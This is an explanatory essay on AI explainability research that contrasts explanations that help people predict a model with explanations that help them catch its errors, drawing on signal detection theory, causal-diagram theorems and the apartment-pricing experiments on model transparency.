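# Explanations that make a model predictable versus explanations that expose its mistakes

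## What is the difference between predicting a model and catching its mistakes?

In artificial intelligence research, an explanation is information that helps a person understand a model's output, such as a highlighted patch on an image or a paragraph of argument. People want explanations mainly to predict how a model will behave and to judge whether a particular answer is right. An explanation can help with one of these tasks without helping with the other, and researchers use different tests to measure how well it helps with each.

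*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that highlights possible bleeding on head CT scans and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Many people may oversee this one model, including a radiologist who corrects its output for one patient and a clinical safety officer who watches its behaviour over many. The safety officer has to know in advance what the tool will do, such as whether it will flag old, healed bleeds or how it will handle scans from a new machine. The radiologist already has the tool's answer and has to decide whether to accept it.

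For any scan x, there is a true answer, f(x), and the model's answer, g(x). The model makes an error when the two differ. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested how well people understood models. They knew of no behavioural measure of understanding that did not test whether people could identify the true answer, the model's answer, or the model's error. The safety officer wants to know g(x), while the radiologist wants to know f(x) and, once the tool has answered, tries to find it by asking whether the tool has made an error.

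### One hundred scans

Suppose the tool answers yes or no on each of 100 scans and is right on 80. Person A, the safety officer, knows the tool's rule, which we'll assume is simply to answer yes if the scan shows a bright patch above a certain size. She isn't a radiologist, so she accepts every answer. By applying the rule, she can predict all 100 answers correctly, but she catches none of the 20 errors.

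Person B, the radiologist, knows about brains but has never seen the rule. She is right on 90% of the scans the tool gets right (72 of 80) and 90% of those it gets wrong (18 of 20). To predict the tool, she assumes it will give the answer she thinks is true. This works on the 72 scans where both are right and the 2 where both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must give the same wrong one. So she predicts the tool correctly on 74 of the 100 scans. When she sees the tool's answers and flags those she disagrees with, she catches 18 of the 20 errors but also flags 8 correct answers.

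| | Correct predictions of the tool | Errors caught, of 20 | Right answers rejected, of 80 | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Person B | 74 | 18 | 8 | 90 |

Judged by how well they predict the tool, A understands it perfectly and B only moderately well. Yet nobody would choose A to check the tool's output before it affects a patient. Real overseers know something about both the tool's rule and the subject, and anyone who knew both completely would also know every error.

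### What an explanation can look like

A *feature-importance explanation*, which some papers call an attribution, shows how much each part of the input counted towards the model's output. The highlighted region on the scan is one example. In a text, it is usually a set of coloured words. A *rationale* is an argument in ordinary language for the model's answer, and a language model now usually writes it. A *self-explanation* is a language model's account of why it gave its own answer. It may come after the answer, as a justification, or before it, as step-by-step reasoning.

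An explanation can also quote evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a system that answers "Ulm, Germany" when someone asks where Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that states it. A reader can check that at a glance. Highlights help much less in checking a model that has wrongly labelled a film review positive, because the review praises the special effects early on but calls the film terrible at the end. Both explanations use highlights, but they differ in *verifiability*, which is how far an explanation lets a person check the answer with less effort than solving the problem.

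In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where one model argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is right.

### Measuring prediction

*Simulation accuracy*, or *simulatability*, is how often a person correctly predicts what a model will output. Because experiments with people are expensive, researchers increasingly use a language model in place of the person. The score alone can be misleading, since Person B scored 74 while knowing nothing about the tool.

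The usual remedy is to test people with and without the explanation and compare the results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reported the first experiments to fully isolate the effect of explanations. Only two of the five methods it tested brought clear gains, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which methods helped.

A common version today is *counterfactual simulation*: predicting what the model would output on a changed input, after seeing its original answer and usually its explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran it as follows. A model reads a passage and answers a question about it. The experimenters swap in a different question about the same passage and record the model's answer to that one. A predictor, here another language model, sees the original question and answer and guesses the second answer. It then guesses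 again with the explanation of the first answer in view. The explanation's score is

Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

In one case, the second question asked for the founding date of an Office of Eastern Medicine, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. When shown the model's step-by-step reasoning, which included the mismatch, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would give no answer. The scoring compares the guess only with the model's actual output, so if the model had invented a date, the predictor would have scored by predicting that date.

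Taking the difference does not remove every problem, because a predictor that solves the task for itself, as Person B does, may hardly use the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in language-model predictors, using test sets in which the model was right on half the items and wrong on the other half. Balancing the set this way is a good idea because Person B would correctly predict the model on 45 of the 50 items it got right but only 5 of the 50 it got wrong, so her score would drop from 74 to 50, the same as guessing at random.

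The language models did better than that. On several datasets they scored above 70% when given only a task description and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores only a little. Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the predictors ignored the explanations, but a predictor can clearly score high on such a test without having learned how the model works.

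### Measuring whether people catch errors

*Error detection* is how often a person recognises that an output is wrong, compared with how often they reject a correct one. False rejections matter because someone who rejected all 100 of the tool's answers would catch all 20 errors but also reject 80 correct answers.

Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which separates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how different right and wrong answers look to the person. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects. The usual formula for sensitivity is

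d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For Person B the proportions are 90% and 10%, so d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. The person who rejects everything has no sensitivity at all, only an extreme criterion.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a case where the catch rate alone would have been badly misleading. Five language models acted as overseers, auditing restaurant recommendations. Half the recommendations contained a planted error, and the overseers could always see the evidence against it. The recommendations varied in how much detail they gave about how they had been checked. The overseers' pooled catch rate was at least 99% at every level of detail, but as the detail increased, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting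 96%. Because the overseers were language models, the result may not carry over to people.

Many studies measure *reliance*, which is whether people accept or reject a model's answers. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, *underreliance* is rejecting a right one, and *appropriate reliance* is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Person A overrelies on all 20 of the model's wrong answers, while Person B overrelies on 2 of them and underrelies on 8 right answers.

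In the typical experiment, the participant decides, sees the model's advice, and decides again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this kind of sequence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the participant's first decision already matches the advice, the experimenter can infer nothing about reliance. Person B would initially agree with the tool on 74 scans, so only the other 26 could reveal anything about reliance.

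Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition. If a person who is right 60% of the time defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and the system happens to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though deferring was obviously sensible. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the person goes with whichever she should expect to do better, herself or the system. Their objection seems right for single decisions. Over many decisions, though, the usual definition captures whether she can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, which theirs can miss.

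*Complementary performance*, or *synergy*, is a harder standard, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either does alone. Neither A nor B meets it. A gets 80 answers right, the same as the tool. B gets 90, the same as she would without the tool, because she overrules it whenever they disagree. To do better, she would have to know which of her 26 objections to drop. If an explanation led her to withdraw 4 of the 8 mistaken objections and keep the other 22, the pair would get 94 right.

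*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people classified images of birds. The AI was 73% accurate and the people 81%, but together they reached 90%, more accurate than either alone. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, the people 55%, and the two together 69%, so the people would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers.

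The second pattern is more common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updates the same team's 2024 analysis with experiments on generative AI. On average, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The update also links explanations with larger gains over unaided people, which the 2024 analysis had not found. The paper describes this link as exploratory. Such a gain is also weak evidence that people catch the model's mistakes, because a person who knows little will also improve by accepting everything from a good model.

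### Who needs which

An auditor who must certify that a lending model obeys the law needs to know both how it will treat applications nobody has submitted yet and where it goes wrong. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues, doctors and judges mainly need the true answer. A loan applicant may care most about the model's errors, because an error is grounds for appeal. Like the radiologist, but often without her expertise, people who grade a language model's answers for training need to catch its mistakes, because training rewards the ones they miss.

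Developers look for errors so they can change the model, and they can find them by combining knowledge of how the model behaves with knowledge of the subject it makes predictions about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Anyone who learns that rule can predict the model better, but they need some knowledge of hospitals to see the danger. Asthma patients had died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

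### Where the tests came from

Simulatability was first used in this literature to describe models. Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and listed several things it might mean. One was simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A deep decision tree may be less simulatable than a compact neural network, and a model can be simulatable whether or not its output is correct.

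In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wanted to judge explanations in general, "regardless of the correctness of the associated prediction". So they proposed testing predictability through forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output. They also proposed counterfactual simulation, though in their version the person says what would have to change in the input to produce a desired output. They put finding errors in a separate category of tests, in which experts perform real tasks. They considered those tests the most direct evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, and the most expensive to run.

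Two years later Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran both kinds of simulation, along with a task they called verification, which sounds like error detection. They invented aliens with tastes in food and reactions to medicine so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. For verification, participants read a set of rules and some facts about an alien, then checked whether a recommendation fitted the rules. The rules were the only truth about the aliens, so Person A, who knows the rule and nothing else, would catch every mistake.

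## Can knowing what a model will do tell you whether it is right?

Unlike the rules in the alien experiment, a real model's rule only approximates the truth. Someone who has learned the rule still has to find out where it fails, and Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model isn't enough for this without some knowledge of the subject.

### The framework

Chen, Feng and colleagues define an error indicator, z(x), which is 1 if the model's answer g(x) differs from the true answer f(x) and 0 if they match. They add a superscript H, for "human", to represent a person's beliefs about each of the three. fᴴ is what she thinks the right answer is, gᴴ is what she thinks the model will answer, and zᴴ is whether she thinks the model is wrong. A simulation test measures how closely gᴴ matches g, and an error-detection test measures how closely zᴴ matches z.

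H on its own stands for what she knows or believes about the subject, such as where the prostate lies in a scan or that older people reoffend less. These beliefs can be mistaken. H doesn't include general skills, such as telling red from blue on a heatmap.

The argument uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first helps determine the second. One half represents the world. The input leads to the model's answer through g and is linked to the true answer through f, and the two answers together determine z. The other half represents the person, whose three guesses all come from the input and H. At first, no arrow runs from the world's answers to her guesses, and none of her guesses can improve unless something adds one.

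One way to add an arrow is to show the radiologist something. Chen, Feng and colleagues define an operator, "show", which sets a guess equal to the fact it is about and removes all other influences on it. For example, once the radiologist has seen the tool's answer, her guess about that answer matches it.

How much this helps her depends on whether she already knows f. In what the paper calls an *emulation* task, such as sorting news stories by topic, people's own labels define the truth, so she can compare the model's answer with her own and spot every error. In a *discovery* task, such as predicting who will reoffend or which hotel reviews are fake, she doesn't know the truth, and seeing the model's answer settles only gᴴ. She might notice an error and change her mind because of it, or she might adopt the model's answer and therefore conclude that there was no error. An experiment that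 records only her final accuracy can't distinguish these two cases.

### Why explaining the model isn't enough

Now add an explanation computed from g, as most feature-importance explanations are.

Suppose first that the model's answer is hidden and she has to guess it. The explanation can improve her guess because it and the answer both come from g. The paper's first theorem proves only that this improvement is possible. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a theoretical study of models that work on tables of data, warns that an explanation of a single decision may carry no information about the model even when the computation is exact. Better presentation can't supply the missing information. She may also need to know something else, such as how complicated the model's decision function is.

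Next suppose she can see the model's answer. She has nothing left to predict on this case, so the explanation can only be useful for f or z. But the only path from the explanation to the true answer runs back through the model and the input. In diagrams like this, she can't learn anything about one item from another if every path between them passes through something she already knows. So once she has seen the model's answer, the explanation adds nothing about the true answer or about whether the model has made an error. If she knows nothing about the subject, her best policy is still to accept the model's answer every time, as it was before she had the explanation.

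That is the second theorem. Its corollary is that in discovery tasks, complementary performance is impossible unless we assume something about H.

In the paper's example, an alien who can't read any human language looks at newspaper articles that a model has sorted by topic. If the model highlights "basketball" in an article it has labelled as sport, the alien learns that the model connects that string of characters with that label, but has no way to judge whether that connection is right.

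Chen, Feng and colleagues seem to overstate the point when they say the alien learns nothing about what belongs in the sports category. If the alien knew that the model was usually right, it could copy the model's rule and sort new articles almost as well. But it couldn't find the articles on which the rule fails, because it has only the rule to judge them by. An appendix on learning over many cases describes the limit more accurately: without intuitions about the task, a person's understanding of the truth can't go beyond the model.

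### The novice and the loan officer

Knowing what a model will do can help a person judge whether it is right if they also know something about f, the correct answer. Someone who knows both f and the model's answer, g, in a given case also knows whether the model is wrong, z. When there are only two possible answers, any two of f, g and z determine the third, so knowing the correct answer and where the model goes wrong also lets a person predict the model.

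Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose income exceeds $50,000. Of 100 applicants, 60 earn more than that and 40 earn less. The ideal policy would be the same, except that it would reject anyone who was recently bankrupt, because those applicants will default whatever they earn. Six of the 60 were recently bankrupt, so the model is right about 94 applicants and wrongly approves the other six.

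A novice who learns the income rule can predict all 100 decisions, but the 60 approvals look alike to her. Even if someone told her that six were wrong, she could only pick six at random, and she would catch 0.6 errors on average.

A loan officer who knows that recent bankrupts default can also use the same rule to find the model's wrong approvals. Since the model uses only income, these must be the applicants who earn over $50,000 and have a recent bankruptcy. She can identify exactly those six before the model processes any applications.

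With unlimited time, she could have found the same six errors without the rule, by going through all the files and comparing each decision with her own judgement. The rule lets her work out the errors in advance and go straight to the bankruptcies. The rule also helps if she is less sure of her judgement. She might think that a recent bankrupt will usually default, but that a valuable house could make up for the bankruptcy. An approval could then mean that the model had taken the house into account. Once she knows that the model looks only at income, she can rule that out. An explanation like this does nothing for a person who knows nothing about lending, and little for one who can already settle every case at a glance.

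The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for asthma patients is a real example of this. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), an expert could fix the model by setting the weight of the asthma term to zero.

Chen, Feng and colleagues write that a person in such cases can judge whether the model used relevant information and whether it used that information in the right direction. For example, if a model counts someone's high level of education as evidence that he will reoffend, a person who believes that education makes reoffending less likely has a reason to doubt the prediction.

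Such judgements are only as reliable as the knowledge behind them. In one of the paper's examples, a model treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. The word is a useful clue in that dataset because crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would still call the word irrelevant and distrust the answer. A person who rejected every answer based on "Chicago" would reject some correct ones. If she worked out why the word mattered, the explanation would have taught her something new about fake reviews.

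### What the proof takes for granted

The second theorem covers only explanations computed from the model alone. To avoid this limit, Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding information about f (the correct answers) or z (the model's errors) to the explanation. They give the hypothetical example of telling people that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" counts heavily, which even someone with no intuitions about the task could use.

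The proof also treats the person's understanding as fixed while she looks at one case, so it leaves out anything she might learn from feedback over many cases. It applies to classification, and the authors say that defining a model error for models that write free text still needs a lot of work.

For language models, the assumption that g(x) is the best answer the model can give seems shakiest. If the model contained better information than its answer reflects, an explanation could bring that information out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on about 1,700 factual questions. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any ranking based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had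 not produced that answer in any of 1,000 attempts.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that a model's scores for "yes" and "no" contained most of the information that its answers left out. They asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes to all of them. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The gap between the model's "yes" and "no" scores, which required no training, was larger for the valid one 89% of the time. Counting an answer as yes only when the gap was large enough raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

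So the assumption can fail badly. A person with no grasp of logic who saw those scores and knew that half the conclusions were valid could split the scores at the middle and be right about four times in five. She would still need to know that half were valid. The trained classifiers needed more information than that. Researchers had to show them which answers were right, so an explanation built from such a classifier would no longer come from the model alone.

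### Hiding the names of the features

Chen, Feng and colleagues recruited 242 people online for an experiment on what happens when people have no intuitions to draw on. Each participant judged whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year, given their age and education. One fact always suggested a higher income and the other a lower one, as with a 24-year-old who had a master's degree, or a 47-year-old who had only been to middle school. Participants also saw an answer and a highlighted feature, supposedly from an AI model but actually made up by the researchers.

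For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 people who could see the names. The researchers expected this, since people who can't judge an answer have little reason to reject it.

Among those who saw the names, 70 had said beforehand that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. How often they agreed depended on both the answer and the highlight:

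| The model's answer | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.71% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.57% |
| Goes against the person's education | Age | 25.00% |
| Goes against the person's education | Education | 22.14% |

The first two rows of the table have the same answers and differ only in the highlight, so comparing them shows the effect of the explanation. Highlighting the feature that people thought less important lowered agreement with the model by about seven points. The large gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is weak evidence about explanations, because people who think education matters most would reject an answer that goes against it even if they ignored the highlight.

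The experiment doesn't test either theorem, as the paper acknowledges. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't measure what explanations added. The profiles were invented and had no true incomes, so it's impossible to tell whether participants were wrong to agree with the model. The hidden-names group also read that a neural network had produced the two features, which might have impressed them.

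The headline result also conflicts with an appendix that lists agreement item by item. For the hidden-names group, agreement there ranges from 39% to 49%. The average is 45%, which contradicts the 70.64% figure and would reverse the finding. The comparison between highlights doesn't depend on that group, so it is the safer result.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) did measure accuracy. Its 26 participants thought aloud while predicting incomes and guessing professions from short biographies, with help from a model that was right on 62.5% of the cases. They saw either how much each feature had counted toward the model's answer or two similar cases from the training data, with the model's answers and the correct ones.

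| | No AI | AI with feature importance | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

This is roughly what we would expect from the second theorem. The feature-importance explanations came from the model alone, and they did not reliably improve accuracy over working without AI. With these explanations, people did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The similar cases included true answers, so they contained information about f and z, and with them people were more accurate than the model and more accurate than they were without AI. The study had 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, so these results are only suggestive, and the paper describes its analysis as exploratory.

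The recordings are more informative about how people use what they know, whether to challenge a model's answer or to excuse it. One participant overruled the model on a truck driver's income because he knew that drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Another saw that the model had labelled a biography "professor" while highlighting medical words. This participant could have taken the mismatch as a warning, but decided that the person might be a medical professor and accepted the answer.

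### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Decision theory gives another argument for the same limit. The *value of information* is how much a piece of information could raise a person's expected score if she used it perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this to explanations. Their ideal reasoner sees the input and the model's answer, and knows how often each combination of them goes with each true answer. If R is the best expected score she can reach with the information in brackets, then

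R(input, answer, explanation) = R(input, answer).

An explanation can't help a perfectly rational person who already has the input and the model's answer, because it is computed from those two things and she could work it out herself. If she can see everything the model sees, she doesn't need the model's answer either. In the paper's words, offering people an explanation "assumes irrationality".

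This proves less about error detection than it may seem to, because it also holds for predicting the model. A reasoner this well informed already knows the model's output for every input. Explanations improve prediction in the first theorem only because the person doesn't know g.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that explanations can help real people, who have limited time and attention. A doctor may get only a rough impression of a complicated scan, and a highlight may be easier to read than the whole image. Or she may know what matters but apply that knowledge carelessly under pressure. Comparing the highlighted features with her own expectations can then help her estimate how likely the model is to be right. But someone who has no idea how inputs relate to true answers, or how often the model is right, gains nothing from an explanation unless it contains information about the truth, such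 as the probability that the answer is correct.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) seems to have found an exception. Participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct and said how familiar they were with each problem. Those who already knew how to solve a problem did best when they saw only the answer, while those who said they couldn't solve it did much better with an explanation. But people who can't solve a problem often know enough about it to check an argument they couldn't have produced. Unlike a heatmap, a written argument also contains claims about the subject.

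The value-of-information approach can also help show why explanations work in some experiments and fail in others. Guo, Ustun and Hullman re-analysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which unaided people captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with how the model worked. In an experiment on whether product reviews were positive or negative, no explanation raised or lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect.

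If explanations are meant to give people information they lack, it makes sense to design them around that information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tried this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's estimate. Some also saw SHAP values, a standard feature-importance explanation. Others saw the same values with certain features highlighted. The researchers highlighted the features through which the model added the most to human judgement, which they identified using true sale prices and guesses that other people had made earlier.

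With no explanation, the model's estimate cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Showing SHAP values alone made no difference (5.88), but with the highlights, which included information about the truth, the reduction was 6.94 points. The researchers had given the model something to add by disguising two of the features so that people would find them hard to interpret. With a second model that wasn't given those two features, the highlights no longer helped: people who saw them cut their error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 for everyone who used that model.

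## Does a model that is easy to predict hide its mistakes?

Seeing the model's rule and knowing something about its subject put the loan officer in a good position to find its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested people in roughly that position. Its four preregistered experiments on apartment prices, first reported in 2018, had 3,800 participants. People who saw a simple rule became much better at predicting the model. But in three of the four experiments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its biggest mistake than people who saw only its answers.

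### The apartments and the formula

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

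Only the presentation of the model varied between groups. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or all eight. Participants saw either the model's coefficients or a black box that produced a price. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of them. Any difference in behavior between the groups therefore had to come from the presentation.

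| Participants | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | 248 | 150 | 202 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | 247 | 150 | 200 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | 247 | 147 | 202 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | 256 | 151 | 198 |
| No model | 252 | 152 | – |
| Same prices, labelled "Human Expert" | – | – | 197 |

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and gave their own estimate. The session therefore measured both how well they could predict the model and how they used its answers.

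Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last two had odd layouts, which the researchers picked to exploit a weakness in the model. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

This works tolerably well for most apartments, but it ignores how many bedrooms there are. One of the odd apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so the formula gives

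$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

With a single bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The model values two more bathrooms, squeezed into the same space, at $700,000.

The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no real price, and they had to assume that the model was wrong about it. The assumption looks safe. Their materials include four real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 925 square feet that sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million. The cheapest was the other odd apartment in the test, which had two bathrooms in 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, $541,000 too high.

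### Better predictions, worse corrections

These are the average errors and distances for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment:

| | Error in predicting the model | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
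| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at predicting the model. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The negative coefficient for total rooms, which meant that extra rooms lowered the predicted price, may have confused them.

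People who saw the two-feature formula departed from the model's prices about as much as those who had the eight-feature black box, although the formula group said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Every group would have done better by copying the model's prices, which were off by less than $180,000 on average for these apartments.

For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The researchers had expected the opposite. In case New York prices had confused people, they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them near the US median. The result was the same. The reported statistics imply a modest gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

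The results for the two-bathroom apartment were more confusing. In both experiments, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the real price than people who didn't, but the two groups didn't clearly differ in how far their estimates were from the model's price. People who had no model came closest to the real price. The two measures can disagree because distance from the model's price ignores direction. Someone who priced the apartment $100,000 above the model's figure would count as having corrected it just as much as someone who went $100,000 below. When the model's price is far too high, distance from the real price is surely the better test, and it counts against showing the coefficients.

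In the first experiment, seeing the coefficients seems to have made people worse at telling when the model was wrong, which in signal detection terms is a loss of sensitivity. People who saw them followed the model more closely where it was badly wrong, but an appendix to the 2018 version shows that they strayed slightly further from it on the ordinary apartments, where it was usually better than they were. That difference was statistically significant. If the coefficients had only made people trust the model more, which would be a change of criterion, they would have followed it more closely on the ordinary apartments too. The second experiment showed only a tendency in the same direction as the first, and the third went against it.

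### When people estimate first

In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. Then they saw its prices and could revise their own. The researchers wanted to measure *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice she receives:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|.

If someone first estimates a price of $900,000, sees a model's estimate of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million, she has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

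The planned comparison, between the two-feature model with visible coefficients and the eight-feature black box, again showed no significant difference, with weights of 0.64 and 0.60. But both groups that saw the coefficients averaged 0.64, while the groups that didn't averaged 0.55 and 0.60, and the appendix shows that this overall effect of visibility was significant. So people may follow a transparent model a little more. The paper's claim that they don't is based only on the planned comparison. Calling the model a human expert made no difference.

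This time, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its prices for the odd apartments about as much as people who didn't. With 802 people in the four groups, a gap as large as the one in the second experiment would very probably have shown up.

### Overload, anchoring, or a borrowed formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the harm had disappeared. One is information overload. People may fail to notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom when the screen is full of coefficients, but in the third experiment they had looked at every apartment before any coefficients appeared.

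The other is *anchoring*, people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number in front of them. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess at the model's price was still on the screen when she gave her own estimate. Participants who knew the formula would have guessed about $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment, while those who didn't tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Person B predicted the hospital tool in the same way, by expecting it to agree with her. The lower guesses were wrong about the model, but they left a more sensible number on the screen. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was each participant's own first estimate.

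If this kind of anchoring explained everything, predictability itself would cause the harm, because people who foresaw the model's mistake would anchor themselves to it. The fourth experiment tested this by removing the guessing step, with 800 new participants and only the two-feature model. After five ordinary apartments, participants saw the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one, with an ordinary apartment between them. The stranger one had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula gives it a price of $1.14 million.

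About half the participants also saw a message with each odd apartment. It pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it.

| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible, no message (195 people) | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no message (202) | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, with message (202) | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
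| Coefficients hidden, with message (201) | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |
| The model's price | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who didn't. Nobody had guessed the model's price beforehand, so the effect doesn't depend on people anchoring on their own guesses, though anchoring may have added to it earlier. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to $50,000 for the smaller one, which was not statistically significant.

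The researchers take this as support for overload, since the message drew attention to what people might have missed among the numbers. The support is weaker than it seems, because the message also told people to act on the layout. Someone who had already noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the model's valuation of them would have lowered her estimate too. The researchers didn't track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud.

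Overload should also get worse as the display shows more information. That seemed to happen with ordinary apartments, where the group that saw eight coefficients was worst at predicting the model, strayed furthest from its prices and made the largest errors. But the researchers found no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected the odd apartments, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment. The two-feature display had only two coefficients and one adjustment, which doesn't seem like enough to overload people.

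Another possibility is that people learn the model's coefficients and use them to price apartments themselves, as the researchers suspect happened in a pilot for the third experiment. Participants estimated each apartment's price, then saw the model and its price, then revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two-feature formula soon began to give *first* estimates closer to the model's prices, which they hadn't yet seen.

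Borrowing the model's formula would improve people's estimates for most apartments. But someone who has come to believe a bathroom is worth $350,000 won't find it strange when the model prices a three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million. In the notation of Chen, Feng and colleagues, the model's rule g has become part of her beliefs about the truth, fᴴ, so she has less independent knowledge to check the model with. This would also explain why the harm disappeared when people committed to estimates before seeing the formula. The four experiments can't show whether people missed mistakes because they had borrowed the formula or because the screen showed too much information, but the first explanation fits the results at least as well.

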